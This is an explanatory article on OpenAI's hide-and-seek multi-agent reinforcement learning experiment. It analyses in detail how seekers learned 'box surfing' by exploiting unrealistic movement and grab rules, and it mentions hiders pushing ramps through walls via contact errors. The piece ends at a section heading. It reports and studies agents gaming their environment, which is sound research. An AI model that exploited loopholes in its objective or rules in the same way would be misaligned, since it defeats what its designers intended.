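# Box surfing, ramp launching and out-of-bounds exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment

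## The game, its rewards and the first four strategies

In September 2019 OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company, published an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek against each other hundreds of millions of times. The agents started out moving more or less at random. During training they learned to build shelters, use ramps to climb into them, and ride on top of boxes, which the researchers named box surfing. At various points they also launched themselves off ramps, pushed ramps out through the walls, or ran past the edge of the arena and kept going.

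*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used hide-and-seek to test whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. In most earlier studies of tool use, agents earned their reward by using an object. Here they earned it by hiding or finding, and either team could use or ignore the boxes and ramps in the arena. Any tool use would therefore have to come from the pressure that each team put on the other.

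### The rules

A team of hiders plays against a team of seekers, with one to three agents on each team. The arena has three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms that cannot be moved. A program generates a random layout for every game, so an agent cannot rely on memorizing one good corner.

Each game, or episode, lasts 240 timesteps. The first 96 (40%) are the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run away or rearrange the arena. The teams score during the remaining 144 timesteps, the main phase.

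OpenAI's videos show the agents as small jelly-like creatures with wide smiles, but in the simulation each one is a plain sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine in the same timestep:

- It moves by applying a force to itself along the ground and a torque that turns it.
- It can grab, which binds it to the nearest object within reach for as long as it holds the action.
- It can lock an object, which fixes the object in place. Only the team that locked it can unlock it.

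The last rule favors the hiders. Either team can lock objects, but the hiders have 96 timesteps to do so before any seeker can move, and whatever they lock stays in place for the rest of the episode unless a hider unlocks it.

Each agent receives only the positions and other properties of the objects and agents in front of it and in its line of sight, not images. It has its own memory and decides for itself, so teammates share no plan beyond what they can observe of each other.

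### The reward

At every timestep of the main phase, each hider receives +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Each seeker receives −1 if all the hiders are hidden and +1 otherwise. All agents receive zero during the preparation phase.

The main phase has 240 − 96 = 144 scoring timesteps, so a hider whose team stays out of sight throughout earns the maximum of 144 points, and each seeker loses 144. If the hiders are all hidden for *k* of those timesteps and exposed for the others, each hider ends with *k* − (144 − *k*) = 2*k* − 144 points, which breaks even at *k* = 72. These sums are undiscounted. The learning algorithm gives later rewards somewhat less weight, so the total it optimizes is smaller. Because points are awarded at every timestep, a seeker that breaks into a shelter halfway through the main phase can still earn points in the remaining half. Quanta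 Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* makes the game sound more all-or-nothing, because it describes the seekers as losing a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round.

Because the reward goes to the team, the hiders' penalty is the same whether one hider is in view or three are. A seeker that already has one hider in view gains nothing by spotting another. Hiders therefore benefit from helping teammates get out of sight, and a shelter that holds the whole team is far more useful than one that leaves a hider outside.

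OpenAI stressed in its post on the work that agents had no explicit incentive to interact with objects such as boxes and ramps, or to explore. Apart from a penalty for going too far outside the play area, their score came only from hiding and seeking. Moving a box during the preparation phase earned a hider no points at the time and helped later only if the box blocked someone's view.

### How the agents learned

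The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses repeated trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Training changes the agent's policy, here a neural network that turns what the agent observes into an action. OpenAI trained the policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small, and ran it on the infrastructure it had used for its Dota 2 team, OpenAI Five, and its robot hand, Dactyl.

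Little of this was new, and some people criticized the work for that. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" and doubted that the result should surprise anyone after Dota and StarCraft. He seems right about the algorithms. But an ordinary algorithm is an advantage for the question OpenAI was asking, because it makes the competition and the environment more likely explanations for what the agents came up with.

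The arena runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that uses the positions, masses and forces of a set of bodies to compute where they will be a moment later. When two bodies touch, the engine calculates forces that push them apart, and these forces are supposed to stop an agent from walking through a wall. The calculation does not include the rules of hide-and-seek. MuJoCo simulates a ramp as a wedge with a certain mass, and an agent can use it in any way the computed forces permit, including ways the designers did not anticipate.

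The opponents came from self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Because the opponents improve at the same rate as the learner, they are rarely much too hard or too easy to beat. Two familiar weaknesses of self-play are that a policy can overfit to a single opponent and that it can forget how to beat older ones, according to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on drones that catch a moving target in a net.

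When self-play goes well, it produces what the paper's title calls an autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges so that each one prepares the learner for the next. In an autocurriculum, the learners generate the series themselves, because every successful adaptation by one side gives the other a new problem. The term comes from Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind, the London AI company. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* explains the idea with a board game. Suppose one person places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into Go, which people have been studying for millennia.

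Leibo and colleagues also had a practical motive. An agent that learns alone can become only as capable as its environment demands, so people have to keep designing harder environments, which is slow. They called this the "problem problem". Hide-and-seek tested a way around it, which was to write one simple game and see how many further tasks the players set each other.

An autocurriculum does not necessarily keep producing new tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so players who keep countering each other cycle through the same three strategies without improving. An autocurriculum can also settle into an equilibrium where neither side gains by changing its strategy.

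### The first four stages

Baker and colleagues counted six stages in their main experiment, each with a new strategy on one side. In the first, which needed no objects, hiders learned to run away and seekers learned to chase them, both rather crudely.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against the walls and locking them in place with the whole team inside. Running had only delayed the seekers, who could catch up and keep a hider in view. A closed fort blocks their line of sight from every direction and can hold for all 144 scoring timesteps. The hiders have to lock the boxes because a seeker can drag a loose one away.

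The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to push a ramp to the edge of a fort, climb it and jump in. They needed much longer than the hiders had, probably in part because a ramp is no use to a seeker until there are forts to climb into. Even then, a seeker has to fetch the ramp, set it against the right wall, climb it and go over the top, and it gains nothing until it has done nearly all of this. Leibo and colleagues make the general point that more complex behaviors are less likely to turn up by chance.

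The hiders responded about 10 million episodes later. During the preparation phase, they moved the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from the fort, and locked them there. Quanta Magazine also shows hiders taking a ramp into the fort with them. Both methods used skills the hiders had already learned from building forts, which may be why this stage took so little training. They needed some teamwork, since they had only 96 timesteps to deal with two ramps and close a fort. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes some hiders building while others dealt with the ramps.

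These counts are approximate and depend on the training setup. They add up to 110 million episodes, but in a separate comparison of training configurations, Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million to reach ramp defense. Different runs or a stricter test of when a stage has begun could explain the difference. At 240 timesteps an episode, the larger figure comes to almost 32 billion timesteps. Batch size, the amount of experience used in each update, also mattered. With the two smallest sizes, 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage in the episodes allotted to them. Parallel computing kept the experiment practical. According to Thor Benson's article *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, lead researcher Bowen Baker said that about 4,000 games ran at once and that the full experiment of nearly 500 million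 games took five days.

Agents that start with some knowledge of the world need far less practice. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with foundation models, which are large models already trained on vast amounts of data. After each round, the agents write what they learned in a playbook for the agents of the next round. They built shelters and used ramps within a handful of games. This experiment tests something different from OpenAI's, because a pretrained model already has a fair idea of what ramps and shelters are for, while the 2019 agents had to learn this from a score of plus or minus one.

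### Was it the competition?

For comparison, OpenAI put agents in the same environment but rewarded them for novelty instead of having them compete. Each agent kept a count of the states it had visited and earned more reward for reaching rare ones. In one version, only the positions of the boxes counted as the state, so agents were rewarded for pushing boxes to new places. The novelty-rewarded agents moved objects in what OpenAI described as a seemingly undirected way, and their meaningful interactions with objects became fewer as the description of the state grew richer. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, built shelters. The competition hypothesis predicts this difference, but the evidence is only suggestive because OpenAI made the comparison largely by watching the agents' behavior.

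It is less clear how far the skill carried over beyond the game. OpenAI gave the trained agents separate tests, and on many of them they did better than the comparison agents, though not drastically better in performance or learning speed. An agent that could place boxes precisely enough to build a fort did not readily use that ability elsewhere. OpenAI attributed this to the agents having learned their skills in an entangled form that is hard to adapt. "Tool use" in this experiment therefore refers fairly narrowly to competent handling of boxes and ramps within the game.

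### Why ramp defense looked like the end

By the fourth stage, the hiders seemed to have closed every route into their fort. The boxes were too tall to climb, so a seeker needed a ramp to get over them. The hiders could move both of the arena's ramps to the edge of the play area before the seekers were able to move. They locked the ramps and the fort's boxes, and the seekers could not unlock either.

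Baker and colleagues wrote that they had believed this would be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the strategies so far had surprised them, and they suspected that the program had run its course. In the TechCrunch report, the team recalls that it "thought maybe that was the end of it". The belief was reasonable, since under the theory of autocurricula a contest can run out of new moves. This game had few kinds of object, and the hiders had just taken away the only one the seekers could use.

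Locking a ramp stops it from moving, but agents can still climb it. A seeker could move an unlocked box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and surf it to the fort.

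## How box surfing works

The appendix of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* shows box surfing in five snapshots from one episode. During the preparation phase, a lone hider locks both ramps in place and shuts itself in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall, leaving at least one square box loose. Once the main phase begins, the seeker drags a square box to one of the locked ramps, gets on top of the box, rides it to the edge of the fort and jumps inside.

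The seeker has to grab the box twice, although the caption mentions only one grab. It first holds the box from the side to drag it along the floor. Grabbing keeps an agent and an object in a fixed position relative to each other, so the seeker has to let go before it can climb. Once on top, it grabs the box again and holds on for the whole ride. At the fort it has to let go again, or it would stay stuck to the box. The seeker has to do all this in the right order within 144 timesteps, which probably helps explain why seekers needed hundreds of millions of episodes to learn it.

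### Why the seeker needs a ramp

The agents have no jump action, although Baker and colleagues describe the seekers as jumping. The agents' movement force acts only horizontally, so if an agent pushes against the side of a box, the box pushes back horizontally and the agent stays on the floor.

A ramp turns a horizontal push into height because a sloping surface pushes back partly upward. Suppose an agent of mass *m* pushes itself horizontally with force *F* against a slope at angle θ. Without friction, it climbs when the part of its push along the slope, *F* cos θ, is greater than the part of its weight pulling it back down, *mg* sin θ, which simplifies to *F* > *mg* tan θ. With a hypothetical mass of 1 kilogram and gravity of 10 m/s², the agent needs about 6 newtons to climb a 30-degree slope and about 17 to climb a 60-degree one. The required force grows without limit as the slope approaches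 vertical, so no horizontal push is strong enough to climb a vertical wall.

Agents can still climb a ramp after it is locked. In the environment code that OpenAI released, the lock action holds an object in place by setting the limits of all its movement and rotation to its current position. Locking may even make a ramp easier to climb, since it can no longer slide away under the climber.

The distance between the ramps and the fort protected the hiders. To step straight from a ramp into the fort, a seeker has to move the ramp next to it, which the lock prevents. A surfing seeker instead climbs the ramp where it is, at the edge of the play area, and rides a box at that height to the fort. Quanta Magazine points out that the height also let seekers see over walls. The game rewards seekers for seeing hiders, so a surfer might start to score before it drops into the fort.

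The hiders could have prevented this by leaving no ramp outside. In a simpler arena that OpenAI used for illustration, agents had only one ramp and could not lock it, so the hiders learned to pull it into their room before blocking the doors. This ramp defense is the last strategy that Baker and colleagues list for that arena. That is consistent with the idea that surfing depends on a ramp the seekers can reach, although the two arenas also differ in other ways.

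### A push that needs no floor

A person standing on a crate cannot move it across a room by walking. Walking works because the feet push backward on the floor and the floor pushes the walker forward. On a crate, the feet push backward on the crate instead.

Agents in hide-and-seek move by applying a force directly to their own bodies rather than by pushing on anything. Baker and colleagues explain that this works whether or not the agent is on the ground, and that if an agent moves while grabbing the box beneath it, the box moves too. OpenAI's caption for its video of the behavior, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced, gives the same explanation.

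This shortcut makes little visible difference while an agent is on the floor, because the agent chooses a direction and moves that way, much as a walking creature would. The designers would have had little reason to notice the difference while agents were running, chasing and dragging boxes. It matters once an agent is standing on something other than the floor.

### How the grab works

OpenAI released the environment code as *multi-agent-emergence-environments*. To build an arena, a user starts with a base environment, adds modules such as boxes, ramps and walls, and then adds layers of code called wrappers. The instructions give grabbing and locking as examples of game mechanics that belong in wrappers, so grabbing is a rule that OpenAI added on top of the physics engine, MuJoCo.

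The wrapper creates a grab by means of a weld constraint, a MuJoCo feature that holds two bodies at a fixed position and angle relative to each other, as if someone had glued them together. Each agent has one weld, which is off when an episode starts. At every timestep, before the physics moves forward, the code goes through these steps:

1. It measures the distance from the agent's center to the surface of each object, taking account of the object's size and orientation.
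2. It rules out objects that are beyond the agent's reach. The reach is a multiple of the box size, 1.7 by default, though anyone building an environment can choose another value.
3. It picks the nearest object that remains.
4. It turns on the agent's weld and attaches it to that object.
5. If this is a new grab, it records the agent's current position and angle relative to the object, and the weld then maintains them.

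When the agent stops grabbing, the weld turns off.

None of these steps checks whether the agent is standing on the object. The code does not compare their heights or check which surfaces are touching. The distance test cannot distinguish an agent on top of a box from one beside it, because each agent is a sphere, and its center is one radius from the box's surface whether it touches the side or rests on top. Any reach that lets an agent drag a box it is touching is therefore also long enough to let it surf.

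Choosing the nearest object also helps the surfer, because no other box can be closer to the agent than the one it is resting on unless the two solids overlap. The surfer can therefore pass other boxes on its way to the fort without the weld switching to one of them.

The fifth step makes the ride stable. The weld holds a seeker at its recorded position above the box as firmly as it holds a seeker on the floor beside the box. It also fixes the angle between them, so when the seeker turns, the box turns with it.

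### Is a box underfoot "in front"?

According to the paper, agents can grab only objects that are in front of them and within a small radius. The grab code enforces the radius but does not check direction. Another layer could check direction before the request reaches this code, but the grab code doesn't show whether one does or how it would define "in front".

The release includes a function that tests whether a target lies within a cone from a given point in a given direction. The paper describes using a 135-degree cone to decide which objects an agent can observe. If the environment used the same test for grabbing, it would not have prevented surfing, because the function ignores height. When a seeker stands near the back of a box and faces forward, the function would count the center of the box as in front of the seeker.

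If the agent is exactly above the center of the box, the horizontal distance is zero and the angle is undefined. The function then treats the box as inside the cone. According to a comment in the code, this can happen only when something is looking at itself. That is reasonable if everything is on the floor, but it suggests that whoever wrote it was not thinking about agents on top of boxes.

Whatever rule the experiment used, it must have allowed some grabs from above, because the seekers surfed.

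### Working out the forces

A calculation shows why a person on a crate stays put while a seeker on a box does not. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI's settings. The rider has a mass *m* of 1 kilogram and the box has a mass *M* of 4 kilograms. Gravity is 10 m/s², and the coefficient of friction is 0.2 for every pair of surfaces.

Start with the person. Suppose they push backward on the crate with a force of 20 newtons. The crate pushes them forward with 20 newtons. These forces are internal to the pair, and they add up to zero:

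20 − 20 = 0

The push therefore gives the person and the crate no net momentum. If the floor were frictionless, their shared center of mass would stay where it was however hard the person pushed. On a real floor, the person can shuffle the crate along in jerks, but only because friction with the floor supplies an outside force.

Now consider the seeker. It applies a force *F* of 20 newtons to itself, and this force comes from outside the pair. The weld passes some of it on to the box. If *T* is the force that the weld transmits and *f* is the friction between the box and the floor, then:

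- for the seeker, *F* − *T* = *ma*
- for the box, *T* − *f* = *Ma*

The weld pulls back on the seeker exactly as hard as it pulls the box forward, so *T* disappears when we add the two equations:

*a* = (*F* − *f*) / (*m* + *M*)

The box presses on the floor with its own weight and the seeker's, so the friction is 0.2 × 5 × 10 = 10 newtons. The acceleration is (20 − 10) / 5 = 2 m/s². Starting from rest, the box and seeker would cover 9 meters, half the width of the 18-meter square, in 3 seconds. The weld has to transmit 18 newtons to the box, 10 to overcome the friction and 8 to accelerate it.

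Riding the box takes about as much force as dragging it. When the seeker is on the floor, the friction is 8 newtons on the box and 2 on the seeker, for the same total of 10. The mass and push are also unchanged, so the acceleration is again 2 m/s². Seekers had been dragging boxes and ramps long before they surfed, so they could already push hard enough, or very nearly hard enough, to ride a box.

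Without the grab, the seeker could exert a horizontal force on the box only through friction, which cannot exceed 0.2 × 1 × 10 = 2 newtons. The box needs more than 10 newtons to start moving, so it would stay put and the seeker would slide or roll off the top. A heavier seeker would not solve this, because its extra weight would also press the box harder against the floor. With these masses, the top of the box would need to be more than five times as grippy as the floor for friction alone to move the box.

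The calculation leaves out any damping in the simulation and assumes the box stays upright. The seeker's push acts above the top of the box, so it could tip a tall, narrow one.

The same mechanics probably also explain the final jump. In the example, the seeker and the box are moving at 6 m/s after 3 seconds. If the box then hits a locked wall of the fort, it stops. A seeker that lets go at that moment keeps its speed and passes over the wall if the wall is not much higher than the box. The seeker can also keep pushing itself forward in midair, because its movement force does not require contact with the ground.

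### Did the simulator make a mistake?

As far as anyone can tell from OpenAI's explanation, box surfing did not depend on an error in MuJoCo's calculations. MuJoCo applied the force that the movement action specified and moved the seeker and box together, as the weld required. The arithmetic above reproduces the effect with ordinary mechanics. The hiders' trick of pushing ramps out of the play area, by contrast, relied on errors in simulated contact.

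The rule for movement is unrealistic. In the real world, anything that pushes itself forward pushes something else backward. When an agent in hide-and-seek pushes itself forward, nothing receives the opposite push, so every movement adds momentum from outside the arena. A physics engine cannot detect this as an error, because modelers have good reasons to apply outside forces, such as representing wind or a propeller. A small machine with a propeller really could ride a box across a floor by pushing against the air, so the rule is wrong only for a creature that is supposed to move by pushing on the ground.

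The movement force supplies the momentum, and the weld that holds the agent to the box shares it with the box. The weld adds no momentum because it exerts equal and opposite forces on the two. Similarly, strapping a person to the crate they are standing on would not help them walk it across a room.

Baker and colleagues seem to take a similar view, listing seekers "surfing on boxes without touching the ground" among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post on the experiment, also distinguishes agents that exploit the environment someone has built from agents that exploit the physics engine, and surfing belongs with the first group.

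### Rules that would have prevented it

Several changes to the environment would probably have stopped box surfing. All of them are hypothetical, and some would have affected other strategies.

The most realistic change would be to apply an equal and opposite force to whatever is supporting the agent. This would make no difference on the floor, which cannot move. On a box, a forward push of 20 newtons on the seeker would be matched by a backward push of 20 newtons on the box, so the two would not move forward together. But a seeker climbing a loose ramp would also push the ramp backward. That could make ramps harder for seekers to use, and without ramp use the hiders would have had no reason to develop ramp defense.

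A cruder fix would turn off the movement force whenever an agent is not touching the floor or a ramp. This would stop surfing, but a seeker that climbed onto the wall of a fort could get stuck there, unable to push itself over the edge.

Changing the grab would be less disruptive because it would leave movement and ramp climbing as they were. The code could block an agent from grabbing any object whose top is lower than the agent's center. A seeker on the floor could still drag a box, because the boxes are too tall for it to climb and their tops should be above its center. A seeker on top of a box could not grab it, and friction alone would be too weak to carry the box along. The check would only compare two heights, but someone would have had to anticipate that a seeker might grab the box it was standing on.

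## When box surfing appeared, how hiders answered it and whether it recurs

The movement force and the grab that make surfing possible were in the environment from the first episode, but seekers took about 380 million episodes to combine them, according to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Quanta Magazine puts the count at almost 390 million and dates the hiders' answer, surf defense, to 458 million. Baker and colleagues give no count for surf defense, so the date of this sixth stage comes only from the magazine. The disagreement about surfing hardly matters, since a new strategy spreads gradually and any starting date involves some judgment.

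Hiders had learned ramp defense by about 110 million episodes. Seekers then went about 270 million episodes, more than half of the whole run, without a new strategy. Baker and colleagues report that OpenAI's default model needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defense. At that rate, box surfing would appear after about four days and the defense against it after about five, so a run stopped after two days would have shown only four stages.

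### Why it took so long

Until it can see a hider, a seeker riding a box scores the same as one standing still. Learning to use ramps had posed the same problem, but with fewer steps. Once hiders began locking ramps at the edge of the play area, seekers also lost their main reason to approach them, because the ramps no longer led anywhere useful.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, worked out how much this kind of reward can slow learning. In their example, two players play up to *n* rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the first player earns a point only by winning every round. A draw or a loss ends the game with no points for anyone. Random play wins all *n* rounds with probability 1/3ⁿ, which is 1 in 243 for five rounds and 1 in 59,049 for ten, so the number of games needed to learn grows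 exponentially with *n*. When training could restart from later rounds, the player could master the last round first and work backward, and the number of games grew only in proportion to *n*.

Seekers were somewhat more likely to discover surfing, because they could already drag boxes and climb ramps. But they had never had a reason to step from a ramp onto a box and grab the box beneath them. If, for illustration, an exploring seeker had a one-in-ten chance of making the right choice at each of five points, it would complete the sequence on average once in 100,000 attempts.

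The learning algorithm also has to estimate which earlier actions contributed to a success, and OpenAI used generalized advantage estimation for this. A second neural network, the value function, predicts how much reward is still to come. When the outcome is better or worse than predicted, the method passes the difference back to earlier actions, with a weight that shrinks at every timestep by a factor of 0.998 × 0.95, or about 0.948. An action taken 20 timesteps earlier gets about 34% of the full weight, and one taken 60 timesteps earlier gets about 4%.

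A seeker that fetches a box early in the main phase and sees a hider 60 timesteps later gets very little direct credit for fetching the box. The value function can make up for this once it predicts a high reward for a seeker on top of a box, because reaching that position then counts as an improvement in itself. But it has to learn that prediction from successful rides, which are very rare at first.

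*AutoDIME* (2022), a paper on choosing starting positions that help agents learn, points out that agents in a larger arena are less likely to stumble on a useful way of moving an object. The hiders had created a similar difficulty by leaving the ramps at the edge of the play area, far from the fort.

### What a successful ride is worth

If a surfing seeker enters the fort 60 timesteps into the main phase and keeps the hiders in view until the end, it loses 60 points before entering and gains 84 afterward, finishing with +24. A seeker that never gets in finishes with −144. Surfing therefore improves the seeker's score by 168 points and lowers each hider's score from +144 to −24.

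A seeker that needs 134 of the 144 timesteps to get inside still finishes with −124, which is 20 points better than staying outside. Each timestep it saves adds another two points, so once seekers could complete even a slow and clumsy ride, training could improve it steadily. Most of the difficulty was in completing the first few rides.

A seeker facing a sealed fort also risks no points by trying, since −144 is the lowest score that hiding and seeking can give it. But rare successes barely change the average score. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and gains 168 points, trying raises the average by 1.68, while scores can vary by 288 points depending on how well the hiders build. The algorithm needs many games to detect an advantage that small.

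### How OpenAI recognized the new stages

The teams' scores were a poor guide to what they had learned. Baker and colleagues point out that reward in a contest may not show whether both sides are improving or both have stalled. A new strategy may also change the reward very little. In Chen and colleagues' small version of hide-and-seek, the hiders' average reward fell only from about 30 to about 25 when the seekers learned to use ramps.

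OpenAI recorded the greatest distance that any box or ramp moved during the preparation phase and over the game. It also counted how many of each the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and by the end of the episode. It plotted these statistics for three independent training runs, along with their average. Agents moved and locked boxes more during the preparation phase when fort building emerged, and ramps moved more in the main phase when ramp use emerged. Box movement in the main phase rose slightly when seekers learned to surf, and hiders locked more boxes during the preparation phase when they learned surf defense.

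The slight rise is weak evidence on its own, because a seeker that drags a box across the floor moves it just as far as one that rides it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that movement statistics can be ambiguous. But OpenAI's videos and the snapshots in the paper's appendix confirm that seekers surfed.

The statistics and videos do not show how common surfing was. Baker and colleagues do not report the share of games in which a seeker surfed, or how often a surfer got into the fort. A slight rise in box movement could mean that surfing was rare, or that seekers already dragged boxes so far that riding them added little to the total.

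### A defense that often ran out of time

In OpenAI's example of surf defense, the hiders lock every ramp and box during the preparation phase and build a fort from three boxes. When the main phase begins, the seekers can still climb the ramps, but they have no unlocked box to move next to one.

Locking every box and ramp and building a fort is a lot of work for 96 timesteps. In an arena with nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has fewer than nine timesteps for each of the 11 objects, including the time it needs to travel between them and build the fort. Three hiders who divide the work perfectly have a combined total of about 26 timesteps per object.

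Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that larger teams divide the labor, which seems right. The gains are modest, though, possibly because some arenas have only three boxes, which leaves little for extra hiders to do.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defense. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock all the boxes. Locking most of them may help little, since a seeker needs only one loose box. The seekers were presumably also getting better at surfing. Surf defense worked only when the hiders finished in time, whereas ramp defense had shut seekers out fairly reliably. That may help explain why hiders took roughly 70 million episodes to learn surf defense, compared with 10 million for ramp defense.

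In another test, OpenAI put trained agents in arenas with more boxes than they had met in training, and the hiders' reward declined only slowly. If seekers had been exploiting every box the hiders left loose, the extra boxes should have hurt the hiders more, but they also gave the hiders more to build with. The result therefore makes it harder to judge how much damage surfing did.

Baker and colleagues wrote that the space of strategies in this environment is bounded and that agents would probably not get past the six stages already seen. They had earlier believed much the same about the fourth stage, but this time the agents had already played nearly 500 million games.

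The last two stages did not make the agents better builders in general. OpenAI took policies from each of the six stages and trained them further on separate tasks. In a memory task, where an agent has to find a box, lock it and return to its starting point, the policy from the sixth stage did 20% better than the one from the first. On tasks that involved building with boxes, a policy from the first stage, before the agents had used any tools, did about as well as the later ones.

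### Surfing needed walls

OpenAI also tested how much the arena had to vary from game to game. Keeping the batch size constant, the researchers removed one source of variety after another and counted the stages that emerged:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
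| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Agents learned surfing and surf defense in all three settings with random walls and in none of the four without walls. Surfing evidently does not require teamwork or a changing set of boxes, because a single seeker learned it against a single hider with seven boxes of fixed shape. OpenAI did not list a setting that combined walls with fixed starting positions, so it is unclear whether surfing requires random ones.

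Walls probably matter because they make forts less work to build, and seekers have no reason to learn to climb into forts unless hiders build them. In OpenAI's example of surfing, a lone hider closes its fort with two boxes and an interior wall. In an open arena it would have to make every side out of boxes, and it may not have time. The results without walls fit this explanation. Games with up to three hiders got as far as ramp defense, while games with a lone hider never got past the second stage.

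This does not explain why the larger teams stopped at four stages. Their forts may have used up boxes that seekers could have surfed. The larger teams may also have needed more training, but the table does not give the number of episodes behind each result.

Random layouts could also help because a few will place a box, a ramp and a good fort site close together. A seeker can complete a short ride there long before it could manage a long one. Chen and colleagues deliberately created a similar effect by restarting games near the end.

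OpenAI saw surfing in at least one other setup. In the main experiment, all agents shared one policy network. When the researchers gave each agent its own, the agents still went through all six stages, including surfing, but needed more episodes.

Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own locks instead of having teammates share them, could greatly increase the amount of experience the agents needed to learn.

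### The scale experiments stopped earlier

Baker and colleagues write that scale was critical to progress through the stages, but they did not measure what scale box surfing requires. Their batch-size experiment measured the time to reach ramp defense, the fourth stage. Halving the default batch from 64,000 to 32,000 ten-timestep chunks of experience only marginally changed the number of episodes needed, though it slowed training. VentureBeat reports that enlarging the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters made learning 2.2 times as efficient in its use of experience, but this does not establish whether a small network could learn to surf.

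The test of the value function stopped even earlier. In the main experiment, the value function received the full state of the arena, including things the agent could not see. OpenAI used it only in training, and during a game each agent still acted on its own observations. When the researchers restricted the value function to what the agent could see, training with the same computing budget never got past ramp use, the third stage. They therefore compared the two versions by how long each took to reach that stage.

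An omniscient value function ought to be especially useful for surfing. A seeker outside a closed fort cannot see who is inside. A value function with the same limited view could not easily separate a ride toward the hiders from a ride toward an empty corner, so its estimates of the seeker's prospects would often be wrong. This is an inference, because neither experiment tested surfing directly. The two experiments do suggest that a small training run is unlikely to produce surfing, since seekers have little reason to surf until hiders have learned to keep ramps away from them.

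### Has anyone else seen it?

No independent case of box surfing has turned up in later work on hide-and-seek. Most of that work used a different version of the game or followed the agents only as far as ramp defense.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, came closest. They tested a system for large-scale reinforcement learning with OpenAI's environment settings, policy design and training parameters, so surfing should have been possible. Their agents reached ramp defense up to five times as fast as OpenAI's. They also reached it in an arena with twice the playground area, though this took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. But Mei and colleagues describe hide-and-seek as having four stages and measured progress only to the fourth, ramp defense, which was a convenient endpoint for comparing training systems. At their best speed, 380 million episodes would probably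 have taken about a day. The work is also not fully independent, because Yi Wu was an author of both this paper and OpenAI's.

Wu was also an author of the study by Chen and colleagues. Their version of hide-and-seek has two hiders, one seeker, one ramp and one box, and an episode lasts 80 timesteps. The agents went through all four stages with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed, because many games started from positions where they could learn quickly. Surfing was very unlikely to appear, since the hiders lock the only box in the doorway of their room and the seeker has no other box to ride.

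*AutoDIME* uses a similar arena, with two hiders against two seekers and boxes that start inside the room. It tracks the agents' progress by the ramp's movement, which can reveal ramp use and preparations against it but not box surfing. A seeker could surf there only if the hiders left a box within its reach.

*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) only loosely reproduces OpenAI's environment. Its agents can fly, so the researchers left out ramps and gave the rooms windows. Hiders learned to run away and to block doors and windows with movable objects. The paper counts seekers flying through the windows as ramp use. Seekers that could already fly over walls would have had no reason to surf boxes. The paper also mixes up units when it claims to have reached shelter building sooner than OpenAI, after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million.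 OpenAI's 25 million were episodes of 240 timesteps each, or 6 billion timesteps. The hiders also earned a reward for closing a door or window, whereas OpenAI's had to discover that blocking an entrance was useful.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether box surfing recurs. *AgentGarten* has one hider and one seeker play in sequence, and it compares how its agents and OpenAI's use shelters and ramps. Whether its version permits surfing depends on how it handles movement and grabbing. Dharna and colleagues include surfing in their collection of surprising AI behavior, but they draw on OpenAI's account rather than report a new case.

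The hide-and-seek training is hard to reproduce partly because OpenAI released the environment but not Rapid, the system it used for training. Mei and colleagues note that OpenAI also did not disclose how much computing power it used. In May 2024 a user of the released code asked whether anyone could reproduce the training.

Simulation speed is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek in a framework that runs many copies of a game at once, and reached more than 1.9 million timesteps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, simulating the 91 billion timesteps in 380 million episodes would take about 13 hours, not counting network training. Seekers could surf in a rebuilt version only if it kept OpenAI's rules for movement and grabbing.

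## Launching off ramps and pushing ramps through walls

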